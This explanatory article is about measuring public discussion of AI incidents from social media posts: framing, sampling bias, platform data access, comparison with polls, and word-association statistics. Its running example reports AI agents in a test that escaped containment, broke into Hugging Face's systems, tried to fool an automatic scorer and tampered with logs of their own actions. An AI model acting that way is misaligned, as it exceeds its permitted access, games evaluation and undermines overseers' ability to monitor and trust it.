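# Measuring public discourse about AI incidents from social media samples

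## What is measured when posts about an AI incident are counted?

Measuring public discourse about an artificial intelligence (AI) incident usually means collecting a sample of social media posts about it, sorting them by what their authors claim or feel, and reporting the result as a percentage. Researchers do this to study how people make sense of a new technology, journalists to describe a public reaction, and companies to assess how much the incident could harm them. The percentage is a different kind of number from an opinion poll result, though it looks like one, and its meaning depends on choices that are too detailed to fit in a headline.

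A case from 2026 shows most of the difficulties. In July, several AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

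### The incident and the talk about it

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to legal and human rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a hazard. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, but it would have been a hazard if someone had stopped the models before they reached another company's systems.

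The AI Incident Database, a public archive, defines incidents differently and indexes "harms or near harms" together. Its page *Defining an "AI Incident"* starts from aviation, where a cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns them. Anyone who compares totals from the two organisations is therefore comparing counts of different things, both called "incidents".

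Both keep lists of events built largely from news reports. The OECD's monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, check that label against the individual articles, and write a title and summary. The monitor doesn't record what ordinary people think of an event, and it leaves out events the press missed.

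Events are hard to count because one incident can appear as several entries. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. It has at least five entries for the July break-in. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) from 25 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) from 26 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) both date from 28 July. The "Skynet Day" entry misdates the escape to 22 July, more than a week after it happened. The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, covers the whole affair in a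 single entry, *Incident 1604*, with twelve reports attached.

A single entry can also wrongly combine separate events. The OECD entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach Government and Simulated Networks in UK and Canada* (2026) combines a British test on a simulated network with real attacks on Canadian government services. The number of entries in a given week therefore partly reflects how long newspapers cover a story and how a program groups that coverage. The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) appropriately presents its fourteen themes as shares of media coverage, but a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises.

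Unlike a database of this kind, which tries to record what happened, a sample of posts records what people wrote, and people can write a lot about an AI incident that never took place. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, days after it had extended an AI tool for managing air traffic, called SMART, to the whole country. The same day, Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked whether the timing was a coincidence and quoted the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who said of the tool, "We're looking at that." The tool's maker denied any connection. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that the FAA had ruled the tool out by that evening.

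The suspicion continued after the denial. The following Monday, Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed expert blamed "SI", for superintelligence, for a run of outages at airlines and banks (Backus, 2026, *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*). In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) thought it likely that "huge numbers of people" now believed AI was the cause and would go on believing it. Greenwood may be right but offered no count or survey, and the headline finding of YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) is about how often outages happened, not what caused them.

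The FAA's contractor L3Harris later blamed the ground stop on two incompatible types of network router. Neal (2026), in *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos*, saw this as weakening Mullin's theory. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that a technician had forced through an equipment change on a faulty fibre line and set off a cascade on the backup. On this evidence, the ground stop was not an AI incident, but a count of posts that weekend could still have measured quite accurately how often people blamed AI for it.

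### Frames, and what they are not

In July, people mostly disagreed about how to present the event. The usual term for this is a frame, and the usual definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In a 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, he described framing as selecting certain aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame doesn't have to include all four.

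The "rogue AI" frame blames the software. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the cybersecurity researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said the system did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". A second frame blames the company. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless", saying it had lowered the models' guardrails, isolated them badly and monitored them too little. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later added support for this frame.

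Others saw a publicity stunt. "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models," a Bluesky user wrote to the columnist behind Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The columnist instead saw the event as a warning sign, a "red-alert moment for AI regulation". OpenAI eventually did too, calling it a "warning shot" in a statement that the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reproduces.

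The social scientist Hannes Cools also objected to the vocabulary itself, telling NPR that talk of an AI acting on its own needlessly humanises the software and shifts some blame away from the company, since switching off safeguards is "a human decision". Hugging Face presented wider access to open models, which anyone can download and run, as the remedy. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that this suited Hugging Face's business, and that the open model it praised had only analysed the attack afterwards.

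These frames overlap, so a post can fit more than one category. Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement a PR exercise and also called its testing reckless. Platformer's columnist held that the labs are responsible for their models but do not fully control them. If coders (the people who label the posts) can give a post several labels, the percentages can add up to more than 100. If they must choose one, the results will depend partly on which frame the coding rules prioritize. Sorting by keyword doesn't solve the problem, because similar phrases can support different frames. "Warning signs" in the Axios headline supports the charge of negligence, while "warning shot" in OpenAI's statement presents the event as a lesson for the world.

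Coding a frame is also separate from judging whether it is true. Astral Codex Ten argued against the stunt theory on the grounds that OpenAI had paused training after the incident, a costly step to take for hype. That argument is reasonable, but it should not affect how a coder labels a post that alleges a stunt.

Meanwhile, the known facts about the incident kept changing. On 24 July Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI had not explained how its models had worked together. The common account then was that one or two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken in to steal the answers to a test. A month later two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents could already produce the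 answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its own report, OpenAI added that it had not known of the breach until a week after it happened.

Writing in October, Higgins (*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, 2026) rejected the words "cheating" and "hacking", and argued that poorly restricted agents had simply followed a logical path to an outside server. This critic's reading fits poorly with METR and Redwood's finding that the agents had tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. But it shows that informed accounts still differed widely after three months.

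The same sentence can therefore mean something different to a coder depending on when it was posted. "The bot stole the answer key" was a fair summary of the news in July, but in October it was either out of date or a refusal to accept the newer account. A post that blamed poor monitoring was partly a guess in July but agreed with OpenAI's own findings by late August. Linked pages can change too. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its original statement, so a coder who opens it in October sees text that a July reader never saw. It seems safest to label each post from its own wording, keep its date, and avoid reading later knowledge into it.

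Frames are also easy to confuse with three other properties of a text, which four invented posts can keep apart:

- **Topic.** "Hugging Face has published its account of the breach." The post is about the breach and conveys little else.
- **Sentiment**, the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever it is about. "What a rotten week for the security team over there." The tone is negative, but the writer takes no position on anyone's conduct.
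- **Stance**, a position for, against or neutral towards a named target. "Delighted about the shutdown bill. Pass it." The target is a bill, which two members of Congress introduced that week, to make developers keep the means of shutting their most powerful systems down. The writer is for it.
- **Frame.** "Nobody at OpenAI was watching the test." This names a cause and a culprit, in a flat tone.

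The cheerful post about the bill may well come from someone the incident frightened, so measuring sentiment is a poor substitute for measuring stance.

### Four questions about one sample

Suppose a researcher has collected 10,000 posts about the July incident, written by 4,000 authors. The sample and all figures drawn from it are invented. Careful readers would agree that 3,000 of the posts, written by 600 authors, present the incident as a publicity stunt. How common this frame is depends on the target quantity, meaning the exact thing the researcher wants to know.

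| Target quantity | Answer from the invented sample |
|---|---|
| Share of posts with the frame | 3,000 of 10,000, or 30% |
| Share of authors who used it at least once | 600 of 4,000, or 15% |
| Share of views that went to posts with the frame | Unknown, since the sample has no view counts |
| Share of adults who believe it | Unknown, since the authors are not a random sample of adults |

The first two figures differ by a factor of two because the 600 authors wrote an average of five stunt posts each, while the average author in the invented sample wrote 2.5 posts of any kind. The share of authors also depends on counting everyone who used the frame at least once. If the researcher had counted only authors who used it in most of their posts, the share could have been lower than 15%.

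Each of these quantities is useful for some purpose. A moderator who must read the posts cares how many there are, and a press officer cares what people are likely to come across. A legislator usually wants to know what voters think, which the posts measure least directly. "Thirty per cent think it was a stunt" would be a false report of the invented sample, even though the arithmetic is correct. Platformer's columnist made the same kind of inference without numbers, going from a batch of hostile replies on Bluesky to a worry about how "many educated people" dismiss AI safety. The replies prove that the dismissive frames existed, but not how common they were, even on Bluesky.

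### From the public to a published figure

Between the public and a printed percentage lie several steps, and each lets in its own kind of error.

People who post about an AI company's security breach probably differ from those who stay silent, and they also differ from one online community to another. The replies to Platformer's columnist mostly dismissed the danger. Astral Codex Ten's round-up, which included many AI researchers and safety advocates, focused on how the industry might slow down. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would have a very different idea of "the reaction" from someone who had seen only the other. Adding more posts to either collection would not have helped if they came from the same circles.

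The researcher then generally finds the posts by searching for words. A search for "OpenAI" would miss most of the discussion between 16 and 21 July, because Hugging Face had announced an attack but nobody had yet publicly tied OpenAI to it. A search for "Hugging Face" covers those days but also returns posts about the company's ordinary business, and it misses people who wrote only about "the rogue AI thing". In November, a search for "AI" would have missed anyone who followed Mullin in writing "SI".

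People or programs called classifiers must then label the posts that the search found. People disagree over hard cases, such as a post that consists only of a news headline. Straight Arrow observed that most national media had adopted the framing of OpenAI's press release, so a user who shares such a headline passes on the rogue frame without necessarily accepting it. Classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose that a classifier misses 20% of the 3,000 stunt posts in the invented sample and wrongly flags 5% of the other 7,000. It then reports 2,400 + 350 = 2,750 posts, or 27.5% of the sample, when the true share is 30%. The share is off by only 2.5 percentage points, even though the classifier mislabelled 950 posts, because the 350 wrongly flagged posts offset more than half of the 600 missed ones.

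These errors do not cancel when a frame is rare. If only 300 of the 10,000 posts had the frame, the same error rates would produce 240 correct flags and 485 false ones, for a total of 725. A true share of 3% would be measured as 7.25%. Minor frames are thus especially easy to overstate, even with a classifier that does well on common ones.

The last step is to add up the labels, and the choice of denominator can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. Suppose 4,000 of the invented posts contain no frame, only links, jokes and questions. The stunt frame then makes up 30% of all posts but 50% of the posts that have any frame, and both figures are correct. The margin of error often reported with such figures covers only chance variation in which posts were sampled, not the choice of denominator or the earlier steps. For a share of 30% in a random sample of 10,000 posts, the standard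 formula gives 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or about 0.9 percentage points either way. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, which is doubtful when 600 people wrote 3,000 of them.

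## How are the posts collected, and whom do they represent?

Researchers can seldom choose freely which platforms they collect posts from. Each platform decides who may copy its posts in bulk and at what price, and can change those terms between one incident and the next. Two studies of the July break-in could reach different results simply because one team used a platform with free access and the other used one its university had paid to access.

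### Routes to the data

Researchers usually collect posts through a platform's application programming interface (API), which lets a program request posts and receive them in a standard form. The researcher sends a search phrase and a range of dates, and the platform returns the posts that its own search index matches. Twitter offered this for free for most of the 2010s, which is one reason so much research on online opinion uses Twitter. The company, now called X, ended free access in 2023. Its Basic plan then cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts and reached back only seven days. The Pro plan cost $5,000 a month for a million posts, and in late 2025 X began testing a plan that charges by the amount of data read. The seven-day limit can exclude early discussion of an incident. A researcher on a plan with this limit who started on 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility, would have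 missed the posts from the days when nobody knew who the attacker was.

Reddit also began charging heavy users of its data in 2023, though it kept a free allowance for small non-commercial projects. It cut off Pushshift, an independent archive that most academic studies of Reddit had relied on, and later readmitted it only as a tool for moderators. Academics have since had to apply to Reddit directly for access.

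Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in August 2024. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved researchers at universities and non-profit organisations. They do much of their analysis inside a secure environment, so other people can't easily check how they labelled a post. TikTok has similar rules on who may apply to use its research interface, approves projects one at a time and sets a daily quota. Project-by-project approval suits a study planned a year ahead but works badly for an AI incident, because researchers can't describe the event in an application before it happens, and posts disappear while they wait for approval.

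Unlike the larger platforms, Bluesky lets anyone connect to its public stream, without paying or applying, and receive every public post, like and deletion as it happens. Because the stream is live, researchers who start collecting after news of an incident breaks have to recover earlier posts from the public records of individual accounts, which no longer contain anything their owners have deleted. Bluesky is also small, with about 40 million registered accounts at the end of 2025. Because it is so much easier to study, its users are probably overrepresented in research.

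Two other methods bypass the platforms' own interfaces. One is a web crawler, a program that visits pages and copies their contents, but most large platforms forbid crawling in their terms and show only part of a discussion to visitors who are not logged in. Companies more often buy a feed from a "social listening" firm such as Brandwatch or Meltwater, which sells searches across many sites at once. The buyer gets a chart within minutes but rarely learns how the firm removes spam or how completely it covers each site. If the firm adds a source in mid-July, the chart will show more mentions of OpenAI even if people are writing about it no more than before.

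### Access under European law

The European Union has tried to make researchers' access to platform data a legal right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and gives researchers two ways to get data. Under the first, platforms must let qualified researchers use public data, such as posts and visible likes, without undue delay. The second covers non-public data, which could include how many people saw each post. A national regulator vets the researcher and then sends the platform a formal request. The second route became usable only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

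The European Commission has so far enforced the first route against Meta, TikTok and X. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made their data access procedures so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. One of the three grounds was that X obstructed researchers' access to public data, including by forbidding eligible researchers to collect it with their own programs.

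The right covers only research that helps to detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public security or fundamental rights. A study of how disinformation about an AI incident spread in Germany would plausibly qualify, but it would be harder to justify a study of whether Americans believed OpenAI. Article 40 mostly excludes journalists and companies, and it doesn't cover platforms below the size threshold.

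### What tests of earlier samples found

The posts that researchers can access may not be a fair sample of what is on the platform. The best evidence on this comes from years ago, when Twitter gave outsiders enough access to check.

Morstatter and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, collected tweets about Syria for four weeks through both Twitter's free streaming interface and the "firehose", an expensive feed of every tweet. The free stream delivered matching tweets only up to about 1% of all the tweets on the site at that moment. With the same search terms, it returned about 529,000 tweets and the firehose 1.28 million. The loss of more than half the tweets mattered because it was not random. When the researchers ranked the most frequent hashtags, the free stream often got the top of the list wrong, and random samples of the firehose did better. The free stream's ranking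 was closer to the firehose's on days when it delivered a larger share of the matching tweets.

That result is a problem for studying incidents because a cap of this kind removes the most posts on the busiest days, so the sample is worst when the event peaks. A count from a capped source can even stay flat while the discussion grows.

Twitter also offered a stream that it described as a random 1% of all tweets. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2018), in *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API*, showed that the sample included only tweets that reached Twitter's servers within a fixed ten-millisecond window in each second. Ten milliseconds is 1% of a second, so the selection was close to random for people typing by hand. But a program can time its posts, and the researchers got their own test tweets into the sample far more than 1% of the time. Automated accounts could therefore be over-represented,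 whether or not their owners intended it.

Many researchers used a 2015 Reddit archive that was incomplete, although its creator had advertised it as containing every publicly available Reddit comment. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, found substantial gaps by checking the ID numbers that Reddit assigns to posts and comments in sequence. They also found comments that replied to something absent from the archive. They judged the risk from missing data to be highest for studies that follow individual users over time or map who replies to whom, moderate for those that compare amounts of participation, and lower for those that only train software on the text.

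None of these figures can be applied to 2026, because the interfaces the researchers tested have closed or changed. Their method of comparing a sample with something outside it is still useful. Each team used a fuller feed, a clock or a sequence of numbers. Researchers can still make such a comparison with Bluesky's open stream, but a buyer of a commercial feed can usually do little more than buy a second feed and check whether the two agree.

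### Search words and what they leave out

Most ways of collecting posts rely on a search phrase, and the choice of phrase can determine the result. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 posts in the invented sample, or 20%, present the AI as having acted on its own. Half of those 2,000 contain the phrase "rogue AI", as do 5% of the other 8,000, mostly because they quote or mock a headline. A researcher who searched only for "rogue AI" would collect 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 posts, 71% of which present the AI as having acted on its own. A search for "publicity stunt" would make the stunt theory look dominant in the same way.

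Neutral search terms are hard to find. "Escape" suggests that the software acted by itself, and "breach" suggests a security failure. Higgins objected to "hacking" because the word already implied a theory of what the agents had done. Names are safer, so a cautious researcher might collect every post that mentions Hugging Face during the chosen weeks and remove the irrelevant ones by hand, though this takes much more reading.

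People are poor at guessing which words others will use. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 undergraduates to list keywords for finding posts on a well-known subject. Most of the words they listed were each named by only one student. A common remedy is to read the first results, pick out new words and search again. This helps, but each round takes its new words from posts already found, so the search can still miss a community that has its own slang for the event.

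A better check uses posts collected without the search. The researcher could read a random sample of Bluesky posts from the days the study covers, or every reply under a few widely shared news links, and mark the relevant posts. Suppose 200 are relevant and the search would have found 120 of them. Its recall, the share of relevant posts it finds, is then 60%. It matters even more whether the 80 missed posts have the same mix of frames as the other 120. If they do, the totals are too low but the percentages are about right.

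Keyword searches are most likely to miss replies. Someone who comments under a news story has no need to repeat its subject, so a reply such as "they switched the guardrails off, what did they expect" contains no word that a sensible search would include. On Reddit, the company's name is often in a thread's title but in few of its comments. A keyword search of single posts will therefore over-represent people who announce the news compared with people who argue about it. Collecting whole threads solves most of this problem but brings in many off-topic comments.

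The time window has similar effects. A sample that ends on 20 July contains almost nobody who blames OpenAI, while one that runs to September includes a second wave of posts about the reports by METR and Redwood Research. A percentage averaged across the two waves would not accurately describe either one.

Late collection also misses posts that users or platforms have since deleted. Some of this loss is welcome, because moderators remove spam. Some of it probably biases the sample, since a person who called the incident a stunt in July and regretted it in August has a reason to delete the post. Zubiaga (2018), in *A longitudinal assessment of the persistence of Twitter datasets*, used the original tweet IDs to collect 30 Twitter datasets a second time. Older datasets had lost more tweets, but the wording of the remaining tweets was still largely representative of the original. This is more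 reassuring for studies of vocabulary than for studies of one heated week, in which the deleted posts may have had something in common.

Language also limits the sample, though studies usually don't mention this. A search in English misses most posts about the break-in written in Chinese, Japanese or French, so a chart labelled "global reaction" may describe only English speakers on one site. Translating the search terms isn't enough, because newspapers in other countries may have used a completely different metaphor instead of "rogue".

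### Why a large sample can be worth very little

A researcher could get all of this right, with every relevant post on every platform, and still know little about the public. People choose whether to post. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how much damage such a choice does:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the difference between the sample average and the average in the whole population. The term f is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinion varies across the population. For a yes-or-no opinion it is at most 0.5, when people are evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and holding the opinion. It is zero if people who hold the opinion are as likely to post as people who do not.

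The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however it was collected. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero. In a random sample from 260 million adults, roughly the US adult population, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.00006.

Suppose 100,000 of the 260 million American adults post about an incident, and the correlation between posting and the opinion of interest is 0.005, which is very small by the standards of social science. The sampled share f is 1 in 2,600, so (1 − f) / f is 2,599 and its square root is about 51. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 51 × 0.5 = 0.127, or about 13 percentage points. If half of all adults hold the opinion, about 63% of those who post will hold it.

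The usual formula for the margin of error would give 0.3 points for a sample of 100,000, which is about forty times too small. A random sample of only about 15 people would have the same typical error as these 100,000 authors, 13 points. The figure of 15 comes from dividing f / (1 − f) by the square of the correlation: (1 / 2,599) / 0.000025 ≈ 15.4.

A correlation as small as 0.005 can have this effect because posting is so rare. In the example, about 4.8 in every 10,000 people who hold the opinion post about the incident, compared with 2.9 in every 10,000 of those who do not. The first group is about 1.7 times as likely to post, which is not an extreme assumption for a subject that angers some people and bores others.

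Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in large surveys before the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. At that value, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

If people who hold the opinion remain 1.7 times as likely to post, the correlation rises above 0.005 as the sample grows, and the error stays at 13 points. Ten times as many authors would shrink the error to 4 points only if the correlation stayed at 0.005. In a smaller sample, a weaker correlation produces the same error. For the 4,000 authors in the invented sample, supposing that all of them are American adults, a correlation of 0.001 would be enough.

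Nobody can calculate ρ from the posts alone, because it depends on the opinions of people who did not post. Weighting the people who posted by age, sex and party can reduce it, but platforms rarely reveal these details, and weighting does not correct for the sometimes large differences in how much people of the same age, sex and party care about AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. If posts come mainly from people who consider AI a top issue, they will be a poor guide to the views of the larger group who think extinction is likely.

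### Posts beside survey answers

The same identity applies to surveys, since people also choose whether to answer a pollster. But a good survey starts with a random selection, records the age and education of those who respond, and includes people who would never have raised the subject themselves. This makes it the natural, though flawed, benchmark for posts.

The most direct way to compare posts with surveys is to use the same people for both. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,129 people who had answered a repeated survey and supplied their Twitter names. Human readers judged from the tweets whether each person was for or against one of four prominent targets, and the researchers compared these judgements with the survey answers. The readers correctly identified most of the people who had said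 in the survey that they were for or against a target. But in several cases, many of the people the readers labelled as for or against had answered the survey differently.

The researchers traced the mismatch to three causes: people tweeted and answered the survey at different times, the tweets and the survey questions did not always concern quite the same thing, and both the readers and the respondents made mistakes. The second cause seems especially likely with AI incidents, because a person can be furious about OpenAI's test in July and still tell a pollster that AI will do more good than harm. The study used only human readers, so better software would not necessarily have closed the gap.

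Even two surveys of the same people would disagree somewhat. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked mostly the same Americans the same questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The correlation between people's first and second answers on how AI would affect the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If people's own answers vary this much over four months, we shouldn't expect a post from July to match a survey answer from October perfectly.

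For the incident itself, the useful evidence would be a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after July. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to bring more harm than good to their daily lives, while 34% expected the opposite. In a second Quinnipiac poll, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and published on 30 September, the figures were 53% and 34%. Quinnipiac rightly described this as "little changed", since the margin of error in March alone was 3.3 points. The share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points in the year before the break-in, from 44% in April 2025, but it did not rise in the six months around it.

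This doesn't prove that the incident had no effect on opinion. The poll question is about daily life, and people may have found a break-in at a repository for AI models alarming without seeing it as a threat to their own lives. An effect could also have faded by September, or something else could have offset it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that even leaders of AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown, so if the poll had moved, it would have been hard to tell whether the July incident was the reason.

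An unchanged total can also hide changes that cancel out. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found confidence in AI to act in the public interest at 46%, almost the same as in late 2024, but confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. In the same survey, the share of people who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. This rise is hard to attribute to the incident because the interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, so some people answered before the news and others after it. The respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, not a random sample.

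The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, seems to directly contradict Quinnipiac's "little changed". Both may be right, since people can come to see the risks of AI as more serious without changing their forecasts about everyday life. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Because the two readings are three years apart, they don't show how much of the rise happened in the summer of 2026.

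Two polls that ask different questions can't reliably show a trend, though it is easy to read one into them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC Center poll from late September. Compared directly, the figures suggest almost no change. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", while the AP-NORC poll's three answers of too fast, too slow and about right add up to 99%. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, and the same two polls then suggest a fall of 11 points.

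Answer options affect poll results as much as coding rules affect the results for posts. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of adults believed AI does more harm than good, far below Quinnipiac's 53% to 55%. Gallup let people answer that the harm and the good were equal, and 52% did. The 39% was still up from 31% in 2025. Semafor reported these figures on 29 July, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before the incident was widely known. The rise is therefore further evidence that opinion was souring regardless of the incident.

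Two other series could become useful if the pollsters repeat them. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, against 50%, 51% and 52% in the three previous years. Responses to this question can change, as the figure was 38% in December 2022. The Annenberg Center found no significant change in general views of AI between its two rounds, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, which shows that a survey can detect a change in opinion over a few months. The second round ended two days before OpenAI took responsibility, so it provides a good baseline for the incident but cannot show its effect.

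### People who had not heard of it

All of these polls asked about AI in general, so they don't show how many people knew about the break-in. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August to test arguments for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before the session, and that many were horrified when they learned of it.

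Focus groups are small and are not random samples, so "most" cannot be turned into a national percentage. The participants' horror is also harder to interpret, because they heard about the incident from a script that Engagious wrote to persuade them. The firm rewrote other parts of that script between the two rounds, so it is hard to say how much of the stronger effect in August came from this one story. A persuasive script can't do much, though, to change whether someone had already heard the news.

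If ignorance was anywhere near as common among the public, the last row of the earlier table of target quantities needs rethinking. The shares of adults who believed that the incident was a stunt or that an AI had gone rogue were unknown, but both were probably small, because people who have never heard of an event have no theory about it. Posts give the opposite impression, and counting them more carefully would not correct it, because everyone who writes about an incident has heard of it and nearly everyone who does seems to have a view.

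A pollster could ask about the incident directly, but would first have to describe it, and the description would frame it. Quinnipiac's September poll came close to the dispute when it asked which was the greater concern: 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Because the pollsters had named these two dangers in advance, respondents who thought the autonomous agents were an advertisement had no way to say so.

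Posts can show which arguments people are making, in their own words, even when they can't show how many people hold them. This needs much less from the sample than measuring opinion does. If 1% of the relevant posts make an argument, a random sample of 300 will include at least one example about 95% of the time. Posts are also dated, so they can show that the talk of a stunt began within days of OpenAI's announcement, before any pollster had written a question about it.

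A list of the arguments found in a sample of posts may leave some out because the search words missed them, and an argument that seems to be everywhere may come from a few very active accounts. The obvious use for such a list is in writing a survey question. Researchers can offer the explanations people have actually posted as answer options, along with "I haven't heard about this", and put the question to a random sample of adults.

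## What does it show when two words appear together?

Nobody can read every post about a large incident, so researchers often start by counting which words appear together to find out which arguments to look for. The linguist J. R. Firth summed up the idea in 1957, writing, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), Church and Hanks proposed a way to measure how strongly words are associated.

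### Counting pairs

The researcher first has to decide what "together" means. Church and Hanks used a window of five words. Narrow windows mostly capture fixed phrases such as "bread and butter", while wider ones capture words that belong to the same subject. On platforms with short posts, the whole post is a natural unit. A long Reddit comment can mention OpenAI at the start and a rogue state at the end, so the sentence may be a better unit there. However, counting by sentence misses the link between "OpenAI" and "rogue" in "OpenAI ran the test. Then it went rogue."

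The next step is to count the posts that contain each word and the posts that contain both. In the invented sample of 10,000 posts, 2,000 contain "rogue", 6,000 contain "OpenAI" and 1,500 contain both. The 1,500 means little by itself, because two common words will share many posts by accident. If the words were unrelated, "rogue" would appear in 20% of the "OpenAI" posts, as it does in 20% of all posts, and the two would share 1,200. Lift is the observed number divided by the number expected by chance:

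lift = 1,500 / (2,000 × 6,000 / 10,000) = 1,500 / 1,200 = 1.25

Put another way, 75% of the posts with "rogue" mention OpenAI, compared with 60% of all posts.

Church and Hanks used pointwise mutual information, which is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio. A score of 0 means that the words appear together in as many posts as expected by chance, 1 means twice as many, and −1 means half as many. "Rogue" and "OpenAI" score 0.32.

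Church and Hanks observed that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting, but they were counting neighbouring words in millions of words of news text. Their rule doesn't apply to whole posts about one event. "OpenAI" is in 60% of the posts, so its lift with any other word can't exceed 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, and its score can't exceed log₂(1.67), or 0.74.

### Why rare words score high

"Skynet", the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, appears in 20 of the invented posts, and 10 of those also contain "rogue". By chance, we would expect 4, so the lift is 2.5 and the score is 1.32. A ranking by score would put "Skynet" far above "OpenAI" because of those ten posts. If three of them had not used the word "rogue", the score would have been 0.81, while three fewer posts would have barely changed the score for "OpenAI".

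Even rarer words score higher. A misspelling that occurs in only one post, alongside "rogue", has a lift of 5 and a score of 2.32. Two misspellings that each occur once, in the same post, have a lift of 10,000 and a score of 13.3, the highest possible in this sample. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) attributes the problem to the formula, which uses only proportions and ignores how much evidence is behind them.

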